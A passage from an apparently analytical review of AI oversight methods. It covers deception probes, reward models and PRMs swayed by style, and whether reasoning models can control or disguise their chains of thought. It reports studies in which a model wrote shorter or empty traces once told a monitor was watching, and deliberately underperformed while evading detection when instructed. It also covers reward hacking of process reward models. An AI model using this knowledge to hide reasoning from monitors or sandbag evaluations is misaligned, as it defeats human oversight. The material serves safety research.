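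Both recital and paraphrase start from deceptive lines, so the contrast between them seems to point to framing, but it could also come from how Gupta and colleagues scored the responses. They averaged each probe's score over all the tokens in a response. In their samples, the recited response is just the line, while the paraphrase adds an honest introduction and closing explanation. Those extra sentences could lower the average even if the probe reacted to the lie itself in the same way. Scoring only the tokens of the lie would settle this. The recital prompt also describes the student's excuse as "fabricated", and a probe could react to that mention of deception.

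These rates also depend on the cutoff for an alarm. Every test case is honest, so the results do not show whether lies would score higher than these cases. If they did, a higher cutoff could remove many of the false alarms.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that probes trained on pairs of instructions capture intent. Each training pair contains the same factual statement, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They leave out the statement's last five tokens, so the probe's input includes "The blue whale is the..." but not how the sentence ends. Because the statement is identical in both cases, neither its style nor its truth can separate the two classes, which leaves only the effect of the instruction.

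Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers and token choices, and calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each factor explained. The instructions explained 70.6% and the factual statements 2.5%. When they repeated this on a 70B model, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%. They infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of what the model says.

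That inference is weaker than it appears from the percentages, because the shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. They wrote 57 pairs of instructions on subjects from white lies to forgery, including controls about jokes and other harmless behavior. The texts differed in subject and structure, but all were statements of fact. With more varied texts or more uniform instructions, the instructions would probably have explained a smaller share and the texts a larger one. Changing an instruction also changes its wording, so the 70.6% combines the effects of intent and phrasing. Of the 57 pairs, 34 express the same general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words. The variation among those 34 would show how much phrasing matters by itself.

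Natarajan and colleagues' other results agree with the stress tests. The probe with the standard instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. On one set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie, its AUROC was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson answered truthfully about the 737 MAX when its role called for evasion, and the probe flagged the true answer. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies classified it correctly. The best instructions for that set raised the AUROC to 0.697, but they were chosen by trying all the probes on the test data, which favors instructions that happen to score well by chance.

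The training label records only whether a model was told to deceive, which is different from whether it did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) raises this objection and reports that, in a game where models answered in their own words, probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares several linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in the make-up of their training data, which determines how well they can separate lying from whatever accompanies it.

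In *Did you lie?* (2026), the wording of a follow-up question had a modest effect on probe accuracy. The paper's probe uses a model's activations as it answers a question about whether it has just lied. Its median balanced accuracy across models (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82. Separate probes trained with questions about honesty or truthfulness each scored 0.79. Because each wording had its own probe, the comparison does not show how well one probe would work if the wording changed.

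Larger and more varied training sets may make these probes more useful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect falsehoods on up to 153,000 examples, and performance on a sabotage benchmark was still rising at that size. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe for each agent caught more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. On one 397B model, the advantage was 25 to 28 percentage points. The false positive rate could be higher on sarcasm or fiction, where literally false statements might trigger the probes.

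## Methods for training detectors to ignore style

A developer can make a detector harder to mislead by lowering its style sensitivity or raising its error sensitivity. Suppose a detector gives a trace e points for being correct and up to s points for being well written. A polished wrong trace can beat a plain correct one whenever s is larger than e, so lowering s and raising e both help when the detector chooses among answers. Raising e does not help when every attempt in a GRPO group is wrong, because only style separates the attempts in this simple model. Nearly all attempts were wrong for the small solver that Tiwari and colleagues trained on AIME problems.

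### Lowering style sensitivity

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) developed Crome, a method for training general reward models, which score whole answers to all kinds of requests. Like Zhao and colleagues, who added first sentences labeled NO to a judge's training set, they changed the training examples rather than the kind of detector. They started with about 60,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash listed the qualities that should matter, such as accuracy and completeness, then rewrote answers to make one quality better or worse while changing as little else as possible. An answer and its rewrite form a pair in which one is known to be better. Other pairs are labeled "tie".

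Let d be the score of the first answer minus the score of the second, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns d into a probability between 0 and 1. The two losses are:

preference loss = −log σ(d)

tie loss = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

The preference loss keeps falling as d grows, while the tie loss is lowest when d is 0. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie loss, which would reward large differences, but the text makes the intention clear.)

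The pen problem from earlier provides one pair of each kind. Before training, a reward model might give the original first step 2.0, the version with the error 1.5 and the chatty version 3.0. After successful training, it might give them 2.0, −1.0 and 2.0.

| Pair | Label | d before | Loss before | d after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4 × 3 = 12" and "4 × 3 = 14" | First is better | 0.5 | 0.47 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
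| Original and chatty version | Tie | −1.0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first pair raises error sensitivity and the second lowers style sensitivity.

Srivastava and colleagues tested ties made by paraphrasing, like this one, but their main method creates ties by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. If the question asks for the capital of Peru, both versions of the pen step are useless, so the model should prefer neither. With this method, nobody has to rewrite anything or list the style features in advance.

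According to the researchers, these ties teach a reward model that favors bullet points to reward them only when the answer is relevant. The model could therefore keep favoring bullet points in relevant answers, where the bias does harm. The ties would also work poorly for training a PRM. The method may place "4 × 3 = 12" and "4 × 3 = 14" under an unrelated question and label them a tie, but the second is false whatever the question is, and a PRM should catch it.

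Another variant avoids both problems by having a language model rewrite the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content while keeping its own style. The two then count as a tie. This variant did best on a test with altered wording and formatting, while ties from unrelated questions did best on an ordinary benchmark. However, the rewriter did not always match the content exactly, and any remaining difference teaches the reward model to ignore content that matters.

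Causal adjustment leaves the PRM's weights alone and corrects its scores afterward. Unlike a length penalty, it doesn't require the developer to name the offending feature. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, treat style as a confounder, which is something that affects both the reasoning and its score. (They are not the group that built PRMBench.) Their causal graph has three variables: the reasoning X, the score Y, and features Z that have nothing to do with correctness, such as stock phrases and step length. It has three arrows:

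- X → Y: sound reasoning should raise the score.
- Z → X: these features shape how a model writes its steps.
- Z → Y: annotators tend to give better labels to steps with certain features.

A PRM trained on such labels learns the first quantity below, but the developer wants the second:

E[Y | X] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z | X)

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

The notation do(X) means that the reasoning is set from outside and not merely observed. Both sums run over the possible values z and differ only in their weights. The first sum weights each value by how likely it is in this trace, and the second by how common it is overall. For example, suppose a PRM would give a step 0.9 with a stock phrase and 0.5 without it, and 30% of all steps contain the phrase. The adjusted score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62, whether or not this step contains the phrase.

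The difficulty is to find out what score a step would have received in another style. Song and colleagues do this inside the PRM. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express each activation as a combination of a few learned features, on more than 190,000 reasoning steps. They then labeled steps as "reward hacking" if they were mathematically wrong but had high scores, and all other steps as normal. For each feature they computed:

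t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₀/n₀)

Here m is the feature's mean activation, v is its variance and n is the number of steps. The subscript 1 marks hacking steps and 0 marks normal ones. Features with t above 4 or below −4 count as confounders. To adjust a score, the method sets these features to a range of typical values, runs the rest of the PRM's computation for each, and averages the results, weighted by how common each value is.

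This procedure does not check that the selected features represent style. Every hacking step is wrong, while the normal group includes all the correct steps. A feature that responds to a subtle error, but too weakly to lower the score much, could therefore pass the test, and overwriting it would erase evidence of the error. Sahoo and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to subtract format from activations. Comparing high-scoring wrong steps with low-scoring wrong steps would at least hold correctness constant.

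Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores in beam search, which repeatedly extends several partial solutions and keeps the four with the highest scores. They combined two PRMs with three solvers. Average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K, and every combination improved on both benchmarks.

The scores moved very little, with hacking steps losing about 0.04 on average. In one sample solution, the PRM gave 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. A drop of 0.04 would leave that score at about 0.93. Altering randomly chosen features hardly changed any scores, so the selected features do affect the PRM's scores. But the paper reports no accuracy figures for the random features, so the accuracy gains have no matching control.

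### Raising error sensitivity

The other two methods try to make a PRM better at catching mistakes. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B against each other. One, the generator, takes a correct step from a worked solution and tries to rewrite it as a convincing error. The other, the PRM, decides whether the step is correct. Their rewards are:

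| Generator's step | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Each model maximizes its expected reward, with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point and a bonus for varied output. The two models take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's examples are original correct steps and half are errors from current and past generators, so that it can still detect the older errors.

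In one problem, the first roll of a die determines how its faces change before the second roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, its only mistake was the method it used to combine two correct probabilities. It found that the chance of a 2 was 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, then took the plain average, 1/4. It should have weighted them by the probabilities of an odd first roll (1/3) and an even one (2/3), which gives 2/9.

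Automatic rules decide whether the generator's step is really wrong, mainly by comparing its mathematics with the original's. They also require the wording to stay close, with a length between half and twice the original's and an edit distance of at most 35%. This is a useful control on style, because a PRM cannot rely much on style to tell a correct step from a near-copy. (The late die example shares little wording with the correct step printed beside it, so either the generator started from a different step or the limit was looser in practice.)

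The PRM could still learn to recognize the generator's style, because the correct examples all come from the dataset and the wrong ones all come from the generator. The game discourages this by giving the generator no reward when the PRM detects its errors, but having a model paraphrase the correct steps too would remove this style cue more directly.

Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to choose among up to five candidates for each step, testing it with four solvers on five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over the best competing PRM, but averaging their individual benchmark results with equal weights gives a gain of only 2.3 points. For one solver, the reported averages are 12.6 points apart, although the largest gap on any single benchmark is 6.4 points.

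The PRM still missed the kinds of errors that the generator rarely produced. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another that used an inequality outside the range where it holds. Adversarial training can only cover mistakes that the generator produces. The same limit presumably applies to *SPC* (2025), which describes a similar game between a "sneaky generator" and a critic.

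PRISM, the method with which Agrawal and colleagues made the Qwen PRM less lenient, changes the training objective. They blame the leniency on training with cross-entropy on unbalanced, noisy step labels. For a right step with score r₊ and a wrong one with score r₋, the ordinary loss and the PRISM loss are:

ordinary loss = −log r₊ − log(1 − r₋)

PRISM loss = −log σ(r₊ − r₋)

Both steps continue the same partial solution. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, the ordinary loss is 1.77, nearly all of it from the wrong step, whose target is 0. The PRISM loss is 0.67 and depends only on the gap of 0.05, so it would stay the same if both scores fell by 0.3. The objective therefore trains the PRM to rank steps but does not determine how high its scores are, so a developer who relies on a cutoff should recheck that cutoff after training.

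The next table shows how the Qwen PRM did on PRMBench after different kinds of further training.

| Further training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| PRISM loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 12.7% |

These results count against the imbalance explanation. The labels in the second row are balanced, because each pair contains one right step and one wrong one, but the PRM accepted almost as many wrong steps as before. The test isn't decisive, because the further training may have been too short to undo what the PRM originally learned.

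Even in principle, label imbalance can explain only part of the problem. If 73.1% of training labels are positive, as in PRM800K, an ideal PRM gives 0.731 to a step when the evidence favors neither verdict. With balanced labels, it would give 0.5. At a cutoff of 0.5, balancing the labels would therefore change the verdict only for steps that score between 0.5 and 0.731. Imbalance doesn't explain why some wrong steps score higher than that. Noisy labels may, since a PRM learns to accept whatever is labeled correct, but none of the experiments isolates their effect.

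PRISM also leaves out the errors that the PRM overrates most. From about 220,000 pairs, Agrawal and colleagues kept the 132,000 in which the right step outscored the wrong one by at least 0.1. They trained first on the easier pairs, which had larger gaps. They argue that harder comparisons make training unstable, which may be true, but the pairs they dropped include the most convincing errors.

On ProcessBench, the gains mostly disappeared. The score that combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions went from 81.8 to 82.4 on GSM8K problems, from 77.2 to 77.0 on MATH and from 66.7 to 64.8 on olympiad problems. The retrained PRM found more errors but also rejected more flawless solutions. On PRMBench, it had the better trade-off between missed errors and false alarms across a range of cutoffs, so its improvement there did not come only from being stricter.

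### Unfamiliar styles and trained solvers

None of the four methods has faced both of the tests that matter most for style:

| Method | Styles absent from training | Model trained on the detector's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Paired rewriting | Yes | No |
| Causal adjustment | No | No |
| Adversarial training | No | Yes, along with a reward for correct answers |
| PRISM | No | Yes |

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on reWordBench, which alters questions and answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The 23 kinds of change include paraphrases, typos, added quotation marks and a different format for the final answer. Crome's training included none of them. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while Gemini had written the training pairs, so the test also shows whether the benefit carries over to another rewriter. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which a 9B reward model chose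 the better answer.

| Reward model | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 60.0 | 21 |
| RRM, an earlier augmentation method | 82.5 | 64.7 | 18 |
| Crome | 87.8 | 72.7 | 15 |

Crome beats ordinary training by 12.7 points on the altered inputs and by 6.6 points on the originals. About half of its lead on the altered inputs therefore comes from judging answers better in general, and the other half from its score falling less when the inputs change. This split is rough because some changes apply only to code, mathematics or safety questions, and some go beyond style, such as adding a prompt designed to elicit harmful answers.

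No model was trained on Crome's scores. In the closest test, Crome picked the best of up to 32 answers, and it did better on GSM8K than the other two reward models. This is a weaker test of a detector than training is, because the model writing the answers never learns what the detector scores highly.

Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B by GRPO on MATH problems, adding their PRM's step scores to a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% with the correct-answer reward alone and 83.0% with a competing PRM. On JEEBench, a set of harder entrance-exam problems, it rose from 43.2% to 58.6%, compared with 48.2% and 51.6% respectively.

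This is encouraging because they summed the step scores, and Cheng and colleagues' training collapsed within 25 steps under the same rule. The reward for correct answers probably helped prevent a collapse, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, since a solver that must still get the answer right has less to gain from polished errors. The study reports neither how long the solutions became nor how the PRM scored the wrong ones, so the solver may have learned some habits that raise PRM scores but don't show up in its accuracy.

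PRISM's training results beyond GSM8K and MATH-500 are mixed. A solver trained on PRISM's scores did better on AMC contest problems than one trained on the original Qwen PRM's scores (9.6% versus 3.6%), but slightly worse on two other difficult sets.

One part of PRMBench contains errors stated with high confidence, which makes it close to a style test for PRISM. During PRISM training, the Qwen PRM's score on these errors fell from 78.5 to 75.6, while its score on circular reasoning rose from 55.0 to 66.0. PRISM seems to have made the PRM better at detecting some faults in the argument, but no less susceptible to a confident tone.

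To test each method directly, researchers could run the same restyling test on the detector before and after applying the method, then train a solver on the improved detector's scores and reword the solver's solutions. Tiwari and colleagues' procedure would work for the last step if the missing control were added.

### Deciding what counts as style

A developer who labels two texts as a tie is deciding that the difference between them doesn't matter. Labeling "the total is 12" and "the total is probably 12" as a tie trains the detector to ignore doubt, including doubt that accurately reflects a weak argument. If the developer leaves such pairs out, the detector may keep penalizing hedges that are only a verbal habit.

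In Crome, a language model makes most of these decisions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* acknowledges this in the abstract of its later conference version, which describes the chosen qualities as ones that are, "or the oracle deems to be", causally relevant. In one example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming, and the language model gives accuracy a weight of 0.3, completeness 0.25, clarity 0.2, format 0.15 and conciseness 0.1. Format belongs on this list because the user asked for a table, but in a mathematical proof the same entry would train the reward model to reward layout.

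Lu, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, try to avoid having to list style cues. They train a decoder to recover the intent of the request from the answer, and use the decoder's error to steer the reward model toward answers that address the request. This could help against flattery or padding, but it would probably do little for mathematics, where a wrong solution usually addresses the same request as a right one.

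Even when everyone agrees that a cue is style, training a reward model to ignore it can lower accuracy, because the cue may carry real information. On held-out pairs from the same source as its training data, a reward model trained with Crome chose the preferred answer 74.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for one trained the ordinary way. The loss was almost the same for a second version of each model that scores answers one at a time. This small loss may partly reflect bias in the labels. If the people or models that labeled the pairs favored a certain style, a reward model that ignores style will correctly disagree with some of their labels.

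Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often the style will change. In the earlier invented example, a detector that relied on the word "therefore" had an average loss of 0.43 on natural traces, compared with 0.61 for one that ignored the traces. Once every trace contained the word, its loss was 0.72, while the other detector's stayed at 0.61. If a share q of traces is in the new style and the detector can't tell which, relying on the word is better on average as long as:

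(1 − q) × 0.18 > q × 0.11

This holds until q reaches about 0.6. For a developer who only sorts the natural traces of one familiar model, q is near zero, and removing the cue would reduce accuracy. When the detector's score is a training reward, training pushes the solver to put the word in all its traces, which drives q toward 1. The same developer could therefore reasonably keep the cue in a detector that ranks finished answers and remove it from one used to train the next model.

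## Models that can change how their reasoning is written

A detector that relies on a style cue is reliable only while the monitored model keeps its style. That style can change because someone instructs the model to write differently, because training alters its writing as a by-product, or because the model adapts its trace to the situation, for example when it learns that a monitor is reading. Most of the evidence concerns instructions, which are the easiest to test. Early in 2026, models almost never obeyed instructions about their traces, which looked reassuring, but by September OpenAI's newest model often did.

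### Instructions about the trace

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (Chen, McCarthy and colleagues, 2026) introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an established benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a programming job, with one instruction about the reasoning trace. Some instructions forbid a word, such as "chromosome" in a genetics problem. Others require an addition, such as a given word after every sentence, or a change of style, such as using only lowercase letters. CoT controllability is the share of traces that follow their instruction.

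Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with the instructions in 2.7% of its traces, compared with 61.9% of its final outputs. The conference abstract's 5% figure for the same model covers instructions like the one about "chromosome", while 2.7% is the overall rate. Scores for the 13 models in the study ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Traces often included a statement that the model was breaking the instruction and then continued to break it, so the failures were not simply due to misunderstanding.

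The measure is strict, because one slip makes the whole trace a failure. In a follow-up for the evaluation group METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) describes a trace in which gpt-oss-120b had to write in lowercase and failed because of a single capital letter. If a model slips in a share s of its sentences, and the slips are independent, a trace of n sentences complies with probability:

(1 − s)ⁿ

If a model breaks an instruction in 1% of its sentences, a 20-sentence answer will fully comply 82% of the time and a 300-sentence trace 5% of the time. Some of the gap in compliance between outputs and traces may therefore be because traces are longer.

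A detector that responds to how often hedges or connectives occur can go wrong even when a model only partly complies with a style instruction. A trace that is 99% lowercase scores zero on CoT-Control, even though its style has changed. Nyandwi and colleagues, who used a looser criterion to judge compliance with an instruction to express doubt, had already shown that a model can shift its style on request much further than a score of 2.7% suggests.

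### What raises and lowers compliance

Larger models followed instructions about their reasoning traces more often, although the effect tapered off among the largest models. Compliance fell when models reasoned for longer and when problems were harder. Traces were least controllable when the model needed them to reach the right answer. This makes sense because a model that can solve a problem without writing anything down can fill the trace with whatever it is told to write.

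Reinforcement learning (RL) also lowered compliance. In a 7B OLMo-3 model trained only on mathematics, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during training. RL often makes traces longer, so length may account for some of that fall.

Telling models that a monitor was reading their traces, or that they were being evaluated, raised compliance by up to 4 percentage points. An automated search for better prompts raised compliance on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly did not carry over to new kinds of instruction.

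A small amount of direct training had more general effects. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned four open models on 240 examples each. A program or another language model made the examples by editing the models' own traces to fit one of six instructions, such as deleting every comma or translating the text. Average compliance on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. One training instruction, to write in capitals, also appears in CoT-Control, but without it the average gain was still 5.0 points. Nishimura-Gasparian infers that the ability was already latent in the models, since so few examples could hardly have taught a new skill.

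Length could explain part of this result too. One of the six instructions set a word limit at 70% of the trace's normal length, so the training may have made traces shorter and therefore easier to control. Compliance also doesn't show whether the reasoning remained intact. After training, gpt-oss-120b put "meow" between its words, but the trace contained no coherent reasoning.

Avoiding a word is easier than avoiding the idea behind it. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, gpt-oss-20b solved a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without naming the principle, and so avoided the word "uncertainty". In a small pilot experiment with 150 CoT-Control questions, gpt-oss-120b avoided the forbidden word and its synonyms in 14 traces, and Nemotron 3 Super did so in none. The experiment then used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, to measure how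 far each sentence was from the forbidden concept. The closest sentence in the 14 clean traces was at a distance of about 0.78, while sentences that did not mention the concept averaged about 0.90.

That comparison overstates the case, because the smallest of many distances is always below their average. The right baseline is the distance from an unrelated concept to its closest sentence. Correct reasoning about a topic will also tend to lie near the topic's central concept, and the choice of question explained about 90% of the variation in distance. Still, a monitor that analyzes meaning could use much more of the information in these traces than a keyword filter could.

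### Higher scores for newer models

The overall scores of OpenAI's models were already rising when Chen and colleagues ran their tests, from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Since GPT-5.4, OpenAI has reported scores by trace length because long traces are much harder to control. GPT-5.2, for example, controlled only 0.2% of its traces of about 10,000 characters.

| Trace length | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
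|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 characters | 0.2% | 0.3% | | | |
| About 5,000 tokens | | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.3% | |
| 750 to 1,250 tokens | | | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |

The rows come from three successive reports: OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and the Astra report as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026). Only figures in the same row are comparable. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI left out one type of instruction, which may be why GPT-5.4 seems to do better at 5,000 tokens than at 10,000 characters, which is a shorter trace.

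The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also show that slips are not independent. If they were, a compliance rate of 16.1% at about 1,000 tokens would imply a rate of roughly 0.01% at 5,000 tokens, but the reported rate is 1.3%. A model that starts out following an instruction seems more likely to keep following it, so length explains less of the gap between outputs and traces than the formula implies.

Trace length cannot explain the jump in compliance from Astra's predecessor to Astra, because that comparison matches traces by length. If anything, matching understates the increase. Astra generally writes less than its predecessor, so a 1,000-token trace from Astra probably comes from a harder problem than one of the same length from its predecessor, and compliance is lower on harder problems.

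The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found a large increase, reporting in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 48% of samples and Astra in 93%. These rates are much higher than OpenAI's, so the level depends heavily on the test, but both tests show an increase. The ability has not risen as steadily in Anthropic's models. Claude Mythos Preview controlled its traces better than the later Mythos 5.1 under one of the two prompts that *Astra is hard to monitor* compares.

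The effect of RL on controllability has also changed direction. Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind CoT-Control, reported after Astra's release that controllability had risen during its RL, unlike in earlier models. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that both RL and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The earlier finding rested partly on a small model trained with RL only on mathematics, so it was weak evidence that RL would keep traces uncontrollable.

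Why this happened is not settled. Korbak found that across several generations of models, controllability was strongly correlated with the ability to solve problems without a trace. AISI estimates that Astra can solve mathematics problems without a trace at a time horizon of 30.9 minutes with 50% reliability, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The correlation fits the earlier result on difficulty, since a model that depends less on its trace has more freedom in writing it. Another factor, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is that models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, so training that targets them may also shape the reasoning.

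### Style that changes without an instruction

OpenAI took the low scores of early 2026 as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor. That was a reasonable inference about deliberate evasion, but it didn't mean that style would stay the same from one model to the next. Training can change a model's usual way of writing even if the model can't depart from it when instructed. For example, a model that can't avoid hedges on request can still use far fewer of them after its next round of training.

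In examples from earlier sections, fine-tuning made the thinking version of OLMo-3 far more likely to acknowledge uncertainty than the instruct version, and solvers trained on PRM scores drifted toward whatever the PRM rewarded. Neither change required the model to follow an instruction about its trace.

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored close to zero on long traces, but OpenAI found differences in how they reasoned that improved a monitor's results on some tasks and worsened them on others. GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions and other changes to a user's files more explicitly, which made destructive actions easier to detect. On moral questions, it less often mentioned that the user's suggested answer had influenced its own, which made that influence harder to detect. Neither change showed up in average monitorability, which stayed about the same.

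Those differences are in substance, because they concern what the traces contain, but others are closer to style. GPT-5.5 often discussed an instruction about its trace at length before breaking it, while GPT-5.6 Sol either followed the instruction or broke it with little discussion. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than either model, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear. A detector that had learned to associate full sentences and explicit connectives with good reasoning could score Astra's traces lower because they are brief.

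Developers can also put pressure on traces by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' traces during RL, which it tries to avoid. It investigated and concluded that this probably did not affect monitorability substantially. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. But the wording of traces can change a lot without affecting monitorability, as long as the monitor can still find what it needs, so a detector that depends on wording would need to be tested separately.

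A developer can start such a test without any labels by counting hedges and connectives and measuring sentence lengths in traces from each saved version of a model. If these measurements change, the detector's accuracy on the old traces is no longer strong evidence of its accuracy on the new ones, and the developer needs to label a fresh sample.

### Shorter traces when a monitor is reading

There is less evidence that models change their traces without being told to. The increase of up to 4 points when CoT-Control mentioned monitoring is weak evidence, because those models had also been given an explicit instruction.

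In a more direct test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server and measured how many of the successful attacks a monitor caught from the reasoning trace alone. When the prompt did not mention monitoring, the monitor caught all of them. When Astra received a message that a monitor could see its reasoning but not its actions, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. Astra's traces were much shorter in this condition, and some were empty.

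OpenAI had ordered the attack because Astra rarely attempted one unprompted, so Astra's only choice here was what to write in the trace. The message to Astra also specified exactly what the monitor could not access. Adding the same message to harmless tasks would show whether Astra writes less whenever it is monitored or only when the trace would be incriminating.

In another test, however, mentioning the monitor made little difference. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the monitor detected this about as often whether or not the instructions mentioned it. Explicitly telling Astra to avoid detection cut the detection rate to below 11%. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the same instruction, the monitor still detected its deliberate failures nearly every time. Astra therefore has a considerable ability to shape its trace, but it did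 so without being asked in only one of these two tests.

When a trace is empty, the substance is missing, so a monitor needs other evidence, such as the agent's actions. A monitor with access to both the trace and the actions caught every attack on the decoy server. Astra also failed to conceal reasoning that it needed to write down. When OpenAI asked it to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during programming work, a monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always detected it.

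### Rewriting every trace in one style

If developers cannot keep a model's style fixed, they can try having another language model rewrite every trace in the same style before the detector reads it. They could rewrite a copy of the finished trace, which the original model never sees. They could also rewrite the trace while the model is still reasoning and let it continue from the new version, but this can change the model's answer.

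von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured this effect. They took problems that nine open reasoning models had all solved, cut each trace off at one of five points, and had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrase everything up to the cut. The original model then continued eight times from the paraphrase. For comparison, they tried six other edits, including a wrong step, a false fact and a random passage from Wikipedia.

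The models mostly recovered from all seven edits, but paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. The paraphrased parts also expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning less often, in 6.8% of sentences compared with 15.3% in unedited traces. The models then kept to the more assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of the sentences they wrote next. After a paraphrase, seven of the nine models wrote traces that were 22% to 62% shorter, while the other two wrote several times as much as before.

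Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover from mistakes. In a further test on logic problems, they added the word "Wait" after the paraphrase. This addition raised the share of problems that a model usually got right by 3.0 points when the paraphrase covered only the first tenth of the trace, but by only 0.2 points when it covered nine tenths. The word helped after other edits too, so it may act as a general prompt to check one's work rather than replace what the paraphrase removed.

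The comparison with the other edits is also uneven, because a paraphrase replaced the whole trace up to the cut, while each of the others affected only the latest step. Paraphrasing may have done more damage because it changed more text, or because a weaker model's prose replaced the reasoning model's own. Asking the original model to paraphrase its own trace and keep every expression of doubt would help separate these explanations.

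A model might also behave differently if it noticed that someone had edited its reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four large open models could detect such edits. They edited half of the traces and warned the models that edits were possible. The models' accuracy was usually only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and it was often below 50% when the edit was a paraphrase of the first half of the trace. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance. They detected edits to another model's trace about as well as edits to their own, which suggests that they do not recognize their own style of reasoning.

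When the models were told that one step had been paraphrased and asked to identify it, they were right only a few percent of the time. Guessing would give 2.5% in a trace of 40 steps. They were much better at finding an inserted step unrelated to the problem, succeeding 42.5% to 89.5% of the time on one benchmark. These results suggest that a developer could paraphrase a running trace without the model detecting it, at least with open models available in May 2026. Outsiders can't edit the traces of the most capable proprietary models in this way, so Napa and colleagues could not test them. Von Recum and colleagues' results show that a paraphrase can affect a model even if the model doesn't detect it.

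Rewriting a copy of the finished trace avoids this problem, because the model has already answered. Dekoninck and colleagues similarly had Gemini rewrite Olympiad proofs before grading. However, the detector then depends on how well the rewriter preserves the reasoning. In a version of the pen problem where the trace contains "4 × 3 = 14, I think", the rewriter might drop "I think" and make the error more confident. It might also correct the product to 12, in which case the detector would approve a step that the model got wrong.

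This trade-off can be put in terms of the two sensitivities. Suppose that style moves a detector's score by s and an error lowers it by e. If a share k of the style effect survives rewriting, and the rewriter silently repairs a share r of the errors, the two become, on average:

style sensitivity = k × s

error sensitivity = (1 − r) × e

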